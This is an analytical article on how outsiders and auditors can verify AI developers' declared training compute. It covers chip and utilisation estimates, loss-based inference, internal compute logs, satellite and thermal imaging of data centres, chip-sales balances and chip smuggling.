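An inspector with access to the logs can get most of the inputs almost exactly, but an outsider has to guess several of them. The length of a run is one of the easier ones to guess. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) reports that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. Utilisation is harder to guess. The Commission's examples assume 50%, but 30% would not be surprising for a very large run. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best utilisation for a given workload and cluster as an unsolved problem in verification, so it is difficult to refute a developer who blames a low figure on inefficient software.

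In the worked example, suppose an outsider knows the number of chips to within 20% and the duration to within 15%, and puts utilisation between 30% and 50%. If the errors are independent, the combined error is about 35%. If they all fall in the same direction, the estimate could be as low as 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP or as high as 5.4 × 10^26. This is precise enough to expose a tenfold understatement but not one of 30%. It also assumes the outsider knows that the chips were training only this model.

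The model method usually works no better for outsiders, because companies have become more secretive. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020. They want a return to that practice, since companies are not currently required to disclose most of this information. Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database of models by confidence. Even those it is confident in may be off by a factor of about three, and those it calls likely by a factor of about ten.

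DeepSeek published unusually full figures for its V3 model in December 2024, and they still caused a dispute. It reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The model method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 16-bit peak, the chip-hours would have allowed 9.9 × 10^24, which implies a utilisation of 33%, an ordinary figure. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, and against that faster peak the utilisation was only about 17%.)

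DeepSeek priced the chip-hours at $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the whole cost of developing the model. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Both claims could be true. The declared run needed about 2,000 chips for eight weeks, and 50,000 chips could have done the same work in under three days. The size of one run is therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's chip count or total compute, and vice versa. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek released the weights, but confirming the tokens and chip-hours would take its internal logs. The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because a company inventing its figures would presumably make them agree.

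Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. That figure includes training after the pre-training stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post noted that "most" still allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. McCandlish's statement doesn't include a figure for any single model, so it can't be used to check how far off outsiders' estimates were.

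### Why capability is a weak guide to compute

A verifier with poor information about chips and tokens might try to estimate training compute from what the model can do. One method uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training. If training methods stayed fixed, a verifier could in principle calculate the compute from the loss.

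Training methods keep improving. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later.

Recent progress has been much less regular. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A verifier who had assumed that OpenAI's compute tripled in each year of the slow period would mistake one year at the new pace for seven at the old one and infer a 2,000-fold increase in compute,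 which no company could have managed.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, with a smaller contribution from AI doing some of the research. gw similarly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then succeeded just as two years of research paid off. These explanations seem plausible, but they combine better methods with more compute, and a verifier would need to separate their effects. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

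Even a reliable link between loss and compute would not be enough, because capability no longer follows loss closely. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) show that the stage's effect on capability can be large. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5, 0.902 against 0.876, but scored 149 against 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

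Reinforcement learning uses compute too, sometimes a great deal. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, judged that xAI's Grok 4 used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. For such a model, six times the parameters times the pre-training tokens would give only about half the total training compute. Extra compute at inference also raises capability, but doesn't add to that total. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability at around the time developers began relying on both techniques, but could not cleanly separate the causes.

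Distillation weakens the link between a model's capability and its declared training compute. A model trained on the outputs of a stronger one benefits from the compute used to train that parent. The Commission's guidelines exclude the parent's training from the count, so a correct declaration for a distilled model can look suspiciously small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely, through distillation and other means. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats distillation as one of several ways for a capable model to stay below a threshold.

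Declared compute is even less complete when a model is distilled from one that is exempt from reporting. Suppose a contractor trained a large model solely for a defence ministry and then, with permission, distilled a commercial model from it. The contractor would correctly declare only the distillation run, and the compute used to train the original model would not appear in any disclosure.

A verifier can still have reason to question a developer's declared compute if the model performs far better than that compute seems to allow. The developer may have found better methods, distilled another model or lied, and the verifier will need the developer's records to find out which.

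### Auditing the records from inside

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for keeping and auditing such records. It is meant to let outsiders confirm that a company is moving compute away from making AI more capable, but the same records could also be used to check a single training run.

Under their scheme, a company logs everything its chips do. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code and data, with pointers to any further jobs they started. Entries for inference include the model and token count, and those for customer use also record whether the output feeds back into training.

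The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the work by whether it improves capabilities. The company publishes the share of compute in each category about every two weeks. In one example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the remaining 2% is customer use that the company later trains on.

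The company also estimates each disclosure's error rate and describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these disclosures where a false statement has consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial filings.

To check a declared run, an auditor could add up the chip-hours of every job that contributed to the model, apply the hardware formula and compare the result with the declaration. This would answer the question that power and chip counts left open in the worked example, because the logs separate training from serving users. The logs must also account for all of the cluster's chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so if the company logs only 150 million, including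 idle time, it has to explain the rest. A company could still reach the right total with false entries, so the auditor would need another test to catch them, such as rerunning part of the training.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the audit's error to about 6%, even under that pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error for a company with 1 million H100s would be 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than twice the compute of the run in the worked example. An audit with that error could confirm the broad division of a company's compute but could not rule out a hidden run. Checking the size of a declared run should be easier, since the auditor can concentrate on a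 known set of jobs.

The scheme can fail even if nobody falsifies a log. Staff may describe capabilities research as something else, especially if the company has promised to do less of it, and the boundary is vague enough that they may believe their own description. Dean and Larsen are also particularly worried about compute outside the company. If a supplier generates training data on its own chips, for example, the company's logs can be complete and still omit much of the work behind a model. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing such things. That wouldn't prevent the practice, but a company would have to lie to hide it rather than just leave it out. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or a group of employees could deceive the executives.

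Government work raises both problems. None of the scheme's four types of workload is reserved for it. If a company trains a classified model on its own chips, it has to record the chip-hours somewhere or the total won't balance. When a company does not keep a customer's conversations, the scheme already lets it record the chip-hours and tokens without a transcript. A company could record classified work in a similar way, and an auditor without clearance would then learn how much compute the work used but not what it was for.

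That option disappears if the company's engineers train the model on a ministry's chips. The chip-hours then never enter the company's logs, and its records look complete without them. The run counts only if the audit covers all the compute a company uses, not just the compute it controls. Otherwise, an auditor could truthfully certify every figure while the same engineers used the same code for a larger run in a government building.

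## Measuring chips, buildings and power from outside

A training run in a government building may never appear in a company's logs, but it still needs chips, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can observe some of these without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, which has published the most detailed method, measures the cooling equipment outside a data centre, estimates how much power the machines inside can use, and converts that power into H100-equivalents.

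### Estimating a site's power

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, and then looks for them in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its staff searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was about 15% a year earlier, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A search that starts from press reports and announcements will probably be slower to find secret projects.

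Outdoor cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, can show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer.

Permits can provide details that the pictures don't show. American data centres normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Developers often install enough backup power for the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less, so an estimate of a site's power based on generators alone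 can be too low.

The cooling equipment is a better guide because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

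IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the servers and their networking use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others, and facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. A verifier who mistook a utility's figure for the whole facility for IT power would overestimate the number of chips by about 30%.

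At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Few sites allow such a direct check. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these reference values, which partly explains the close fit. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

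Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

### From power to chips at Eagle Mountain

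Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* applies the method to a site in Utah. Meta's contractors began clearing land there in October 2023, and two buildings are now in use. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 133 megawatts, based on its dry coolers and regulatory filings. If the whole facility needs 1.3 times its IT power, it would need about 173 megawatts.

The next step requires the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the date, using estimates of which chips each company had bought by then and assuming that chips take about three months to install. It assumes that Eagle Mountain uses Nvidia's B300. The number of chips is then the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. Multiplying this number by the chip's peak speed gives 3 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. An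 H100's 8-bit peak is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so the site has the equivalent of about 151,000 H100s. In Epoch AI's figures for other sites, a B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, which implies that Eagle Mountain has about 60,000 actual chips.

If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true capacity could be as low as 108,000 H100-equivalents or as high as 211,000. A wrong guess about which chips the site holds would matter about as much. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, on the data centre xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, puts that site's first 100,000 H100s at 139 megawatts of IT power. If Eagle Mountain held H100s too, its 133 megawatts would supply only about 96,000 of them. That is just below the threshold for reporting a cluster under the old Commerce proposal, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate is about 50% above it. The method can identify sites that clearly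 exceed such a threshold, but it can't settle whether sites close to it do.

A company's financial disclosures sometimes allow a better test of outside estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a second Memphis site had 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed to go public, it disclosed that the first cluster at the site had about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that figure to cover only the servers, which would make the IT power 239 megawatts. On that reading, the estimate from the chillers was about a sixth too low, which is a good result for this method.

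### Two case studies of satellite tracking

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined what could be learned about two sites from images alone. One was a 100-megawatt data centre that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the site's perimeter and disturbed soil. In April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but it also delayed the opening, which it had originally planned for the third quarter of 2025. By April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

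The second case was Colossus 1, where the utility had published the capacity of two substations. A third looked about as large as the bigger of the two, so the study inferred that it could supply about 150 megawatts. The utility later announced another 150 megawatts, which supported this estimate. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

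Overhead images also revealed a breach of the rules. xAI had sought permits for 15 gas turbines, but an aerial photograph from spring 2025 showed 35. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, and by then regulators had approved 15. This is a rare example of outside evidence changing a developer's behaviour. However, the observers knew where to look, and the limit applied to large outdoor objects, which are easier to count than FLOP.

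The study's author, who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, thinks satellite images are better for tracking construction than for finding unknown data centres or monitoring finished ones. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal the planned rows of racks, but later ones don't show the chips. The study and Epoch AI's work share some data and annotations, so the Colossus case demonstrates the method more than it independently tests it.

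### Is the site running?

A finished building may be empty. At Eagle Mountain, an image from September 2025 showed construction equipment and coloured smears on a few of the cooling fans. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade leaves a coloured trace. Epoch AI concluded that the company was still testing the buildings and assumed that they opened 90 days later, in December. The first strong evidence of operation was an image from May 2026 that showed smears on many fans and cars parked at the entrances. Between December and May, the site could have performed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP if it ran at 40% of its 8-bit peak, enough for fifteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An error of a few months in the opening date can therefore matter more than an error in the number of chips.

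Thermal images are more direct because they record heat from cooling equipment, transformers and generators. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells them, released an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre pixels, which was sharp enough to distinguish active parts of the site from dormant ones. The company launched another thermal satellite in March 2026. Aircraft and drones can get much closer. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reported that a thermal survey of Colossus 1 found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, so those 33 were probably running.

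Thermal evidence can also contradict a claim that a site is open. *Still Cold*, by SynMax, another seller of such data, describes a thermal drone flight over a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, in June 2026. Many listings counted 100 megawatts there as operational, but the drone detected no heat from either unit. Two months later, SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* reported that parts of the cooling system at Fairwater were warm and others weren't, which the company interpreted as partial or increasing load. These firms have an interest in showing that their product works, and one flight records only a few minutes. Measuring how much computing a site did over a three-month training run would take many flights and a way to estimate power use from heat, and the published cases fall well short of that.

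### Sales, electricity and staff

Chip sales can be used to estimate computing power without finding any buildings. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from computing hardware, splits it among chip generations using comments made to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price per chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive announced total sales outside China of 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total was only about 2% too low, but its estimate of computing power was about 7% too low because it undercounted the more powerful Blackwell chips.

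Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two, and its least certain estimates are for Amazon's chips, whose sales have to be inferred from indirect evidence. The figures count chips that suppliers have delivered, some of which still lack a building or a power connection. They also provide little information about who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on.

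Electricity data can show use as well as capacity. A grid connection limits how much power a site can draw from the network, while metered consumption shows how much it drew. Utilities have the meter readings but rarely publish them for a single customer. A site with its own turbines may generate much of its own power, so a complete account also has to include fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that private firms maintain some of the relevant American data.

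The US government has begun to collect its own data on data centres. In March 2026 its Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched voluntary pilot surveys covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Each company was to report on at least one data centre. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the pilots were due to end by 30 September, and the agency planned to follow them with a compulsory national survey. The pilots include questions about on-site generation, which should reduce the problem with turbines.

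Job adverts are the weakest of these indicators. They may show that a company is staffing a site, and roughly when, but the number of posts is a poor guide to the number of chips because a small crew can run a very large data centre. An advert for engineers who can train large models and hold a security clearance is more useful, because it is one of the few public signs of what a project is for. It is only a hint, since the same engineers might spend their time adapting a commercial model.

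### Why training and inference look alike

Most of these indicators measure how much computing a site could do. Heat, moving fans and metered electricity show that it is operating. None of these indicators reliably shows whether the chips are training a model, serving users or doing unrelated work. The Rockdale site in SatVu's demonstration, for example, is a bitcoin mine. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, it uses 700 megawatts, enough for a very large AI cluster, and its chillers and substations warm up just as an AI cluster's would.

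A data centre's user can change without any visible sign. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates at around 276,000 H100-equivalents, but an image from mid-June showed no major change since February apart from some new solar panels. Ownership can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain*, on a larger data centre under construction in the same Utah town, names Meta as owner and user but marks both as speculative.

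A second-by-second record of power use might better distinguish training from serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause and resume together, so their power use can swing sharply, while the load from many separate users tends to be smoother. Only the operator and perhaps the utility would have such a record, so a verifier would need their cooperation, which outside measurement is supposed to make unnecessary. Batteries on site can also hide the swings.

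| Indicator | What it measures | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Images of cooling equipment and substations | Capacity | Imagery companies, often at a government's request |
| Thermal images and moving fans | Use when the image was taken | Imagery companies; authorities that control the airspace |
| Permits | Planned capacity | Local and national authorities |
| Chip sales and company filings | Capacity, usually without a location | Chipmakers and developers |
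| Grid connections and meter readings | Capacity and use | Utilities and energy agencies |
| Job adverts | Staffing, occasionally purpose | The employer |

The last column also affects how independent the evidence is. Developers write their own permit applications and stock-market filings, so checking a compute disclosure against these documents means comparing two statements by the same company. The documents are still useful, because a company that wanted to understate its compute would have to mislead several authorities at once.

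### When the state controls the evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires data centres to report their energy use. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's trade association, puts the threshold at 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. That is well under 1% of Eagle Mountain's capacity, so in principle the reports cover any site that could train a large model. But Article 12(2) of the directive excludes any data centre that is "used for" defence or civil protection, or that sells its services "exclusively" for those purposes.

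A data centre that trains models only for a defence ministry can therefore be missing from both the AI Act's notifications and the energy reports. The classified supercomputer that France is building near Paris would presumably qualify for both exclusions. The energy-reporting exclusion may even cover some sites that also do civilian work, since "exclusively" seems to apply only to data centres that provide services, not to those "used for" defence. The EU publishes the energy data only as totals, so the missing reports matter less to the public than to officials, who could otherwise have compared one site's energy use with its owner's disclosures.

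Permits can also be unavailable. In the United States, federal construction on federal land generally needs no local building permit, so there may be no blueprints in a county's online database. Federal sites normally have to follow the same air quality rules as private ones, but the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a federal source of pollution for up to a year at a time, and renew the exemption, if this is in the country's "paramount interest". The president must report such exemptions to Congress, but the reports would not reveal the size of a cluster. A private contractor's own site would usually still need ordinary permits. Restricted airspace would also rule out the kind of flight that exposed the turbines in Memphis.

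Governments can also restrict satellite images, as the American government did on a large scale in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the American company Planet Labs began in March to delay its images of the Middle East by 14 days. In April it started withholding them indefinitely and told customers that the government had asked all imagery providers to do the same, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Vantor, a competitor that supplies some of Epoch AI's pictures, said the government had not contacted it, but it had introduced its own limits.

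TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported that the restricted area included all of Iran and the Gulf states. It would therefore have covered the data centre at Ajman. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that studies space policy, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this seemed to be the first restriction on so large a region. The reason for it was unrelated to AI, but anyone tracking data centres in the Gulf lost access to new pictures from one of the main suppliers.

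Planet Labs later released about 250,000 of the withheld images, covering nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. In October an imagery reseller wrote in Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* (2026) that the zones where it could not deliver images had also included some places in Europe and North America, but had recently shrunk a good deal. In November, though, Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, summarised a New York Times report that restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The House Intelligence Committee had also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate imagery companies with government contracts. Because those companies depend heavily on such contracts,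 a government request can restrict imagery nearly as effectively as a law.

No single government controls all the satellites. Washington Post reporters used Iranian images to investigate damage to American bases and checked them against lower-resolution pictures from a European science satellite, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply its own pictures of the restricted areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). When American companies stop selling pictures, a rival state with its own satellites loses almost nothing, but researchers and journalists lose much more because the free European images can show a new roof but not the fans they need to count.

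Chip sales are harder for a government to conceal. If an intelligence agency buys 50,000 chips from Nvidia, the sale still counts toward the revenue Nvidia reports to investors, even if nobody names the buyer or the building. An outsider could then know that the chips exist but not where they are.

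## Finding undeclared projects from what is left over

A verifier with a good estimate of how many chips manufacturers have sold can subtract those with known owners and ask who has the rest. This is residual inference:

residual = independent estimate of total compute − declared or traced compute

The total number of chips has to be estimated from independent indicators such as chipmakers' revenue, because a total built from the disclosures would always match them. A country's total is what its factories made plus imports, minus exports and worn-out chips. Subtracting the declared amount from a total also works for electricity, or for the chip-hours of one cluster, but the best public figures are for chips.

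People can easily read too much into a residual. Besides exempt and undeclared projects, it would include chips still in crates, chips owned by small companies that nobody has looked into, and the errors in both numbers. If the estimate of the total is too low, the residual can be negative.

### The world chip balance

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, did this subtraction for the whole world with Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, a figure that is their own judgement with no calculation behind it. They treat it as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest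 hidden cluster.

The "chips" here are almost certainly H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the same Epoch AI total as 20 million H100-equivalents, and the traced figure can be reproduced in that unit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding its separate estimates for xAI and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gives 15.7 million H100-equivalents.

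| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

A million missing H100-equivalents could be only 400,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which would fit in fewer buildings than a million H100s.

The "everyone else" row is mostly ordinary business. According to Epoch AI, it includes dozens of small cloud companies, firms that buy their own chips, and research organisations such as the US national laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity. The row also includes much of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", mostly company-owned projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

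State projects could be in any row of the table. If a defence ministry buys its own chips, they are probably under "everyone else". If it rents chips from Amazon or Microsoft, they are among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced, so the residual does not include them. The Chinese row covers all customers based in mainland China, so it does not show how much compute the Chinese state controls.

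The figures are also going out of date, since the ownership data behind the table end with 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The total must now be well above 20.2 million, so the percentages in this example are more useful than the amounts.

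### Carrying the error through

A 5% error in the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's final residual and enough for ten clusters of 100,000. To notice one such cluster, a verifier would have to know the total to within 0.5%.

The traced figure has an error too. Suppose further tracing accounts for 19.2 million H100-equivalents, and that this figure and the total have independent errors of 5% each. The errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the residual is 1 million plus or minus 1.4 million. That range is consistent with anything from no hidden compute to 24 hidden clusters.

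Five per cent is optimistic for the total, given that Epoch AI's model was about 7% too low even for Nvidia.

How the errors combine also depends on how the tracing was done. Epoch AI had no chip counts for the largest companies, so it estimated each company's share of Nvidia's sales and applied that share to the total. It based the shares on Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies made up about half of its data-centre revenue, and divided that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and investment figures. If the total is 5% too high, the traced amount is also about 5% too high, and most of the error cancels. A residual of 4.5 million would change by only about 225,000. But if the traced companies' combined share is wrong by five percentage points, the residual changes by a million.

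The shares are somewhat uncertain. In some quarters Nvidia described the half as "large cloud providers", which seems to exclude Meta, and in others as "hyperscalers", which seems to include it. Epoch AI adjusted its shares to fit both descriptions, but there is still fairly little evidence for the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle. If companies had to declare their own chips, the errors in their shares would mostly disappear, but the error in the total would no longer cancel.

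CoreWeave, one of the best-documented chip owners in the world, shows how good the tracing can get. It has published its number of chips and its power capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated that it had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's capacity by the ratio of computing power to electricity at an OpenAI site in Texas and got 734,000. The two estimates differ by 6%, or about half the size of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

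Timing adds a further error because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not reach a data centre for weeks or months. If the world total grows by 5 million H100-equivalents in six months, a one-month delay means that more than 800,000 of them have been sold but have not yet reached a data centre. The ownership figures also exclude Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

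The balance puts an upper bound on how much compute anyone could be hiding. With a residual of 1 million H100-equivalents and an error of 1.4 million, a secret programme with 5 million is very unlikely, provided that the traced owners actually have their chips. This residual is too small to show that any compute is hidden. It would have to be well above its error, and even then the verifier would have to rule out innocent explanations.

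### A known owner and a missing chip

Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the chips to an owner but had found the sites of only 15%, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Its coverage of sites has since risen to an estimated 46% of deployed capacity, which still leaves more than half in unidentified buildings.

Oracle is a typical case. Epoch AI estimates that the company bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025 and that about 250,000 were at its site in Abilene, Texas, by September. The rest were presumably at Oracle's other data centres or awaiting installation. Public evidence isn't enough to locate them, though nothing about this is suspicious.

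Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a more troubling case. Its data centres allegedly contained tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips than it had ordered, and the missing ones may have gone to China. A tally of chips by owner would count all of Megaspeed's orders as traced. Finding the gap required comparing the orders with the chips actually in the data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten's limit on the largest hidden cluster holds only if the traced owners are not hiding anything. A company with 3 million H100-equivalents could hide a cluster of about 100,000 by putting 3% of them in an unlisted building, and the residual would not change. A regulator can ask a domestic company for a list of its sites and visit some of them, but another state usually can't.

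### Leakage through smuggling

Chip smuggling is the best evidence of how much compute can move outside known channels. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggling has left no public evidence.

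Trade in these chips broke export rules, but the buyers may have had no duty to report how they used them, so the chips are not necessarily part of undeclared projects. The trade still shows that smugglers motivated only by profit can secretly move hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips came from the largest customers and that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. That would put them in the "everyone else" row of the balance, where 660,000 chips would be about a fifth of the total.

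The world balance could not have revealed this smuggling, because the median estimate is smaller than a 5% error in the total. Investigators found it by following particular chips and companies. For instance, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker SuperMicro of shipping at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, worth of Nvidia servers to China.

Following individual shipments has the opposite weakness, because it finds only a small part of the flow. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Sellers bundled the chips into much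 larger contracts, often through companies without the usual credentials.

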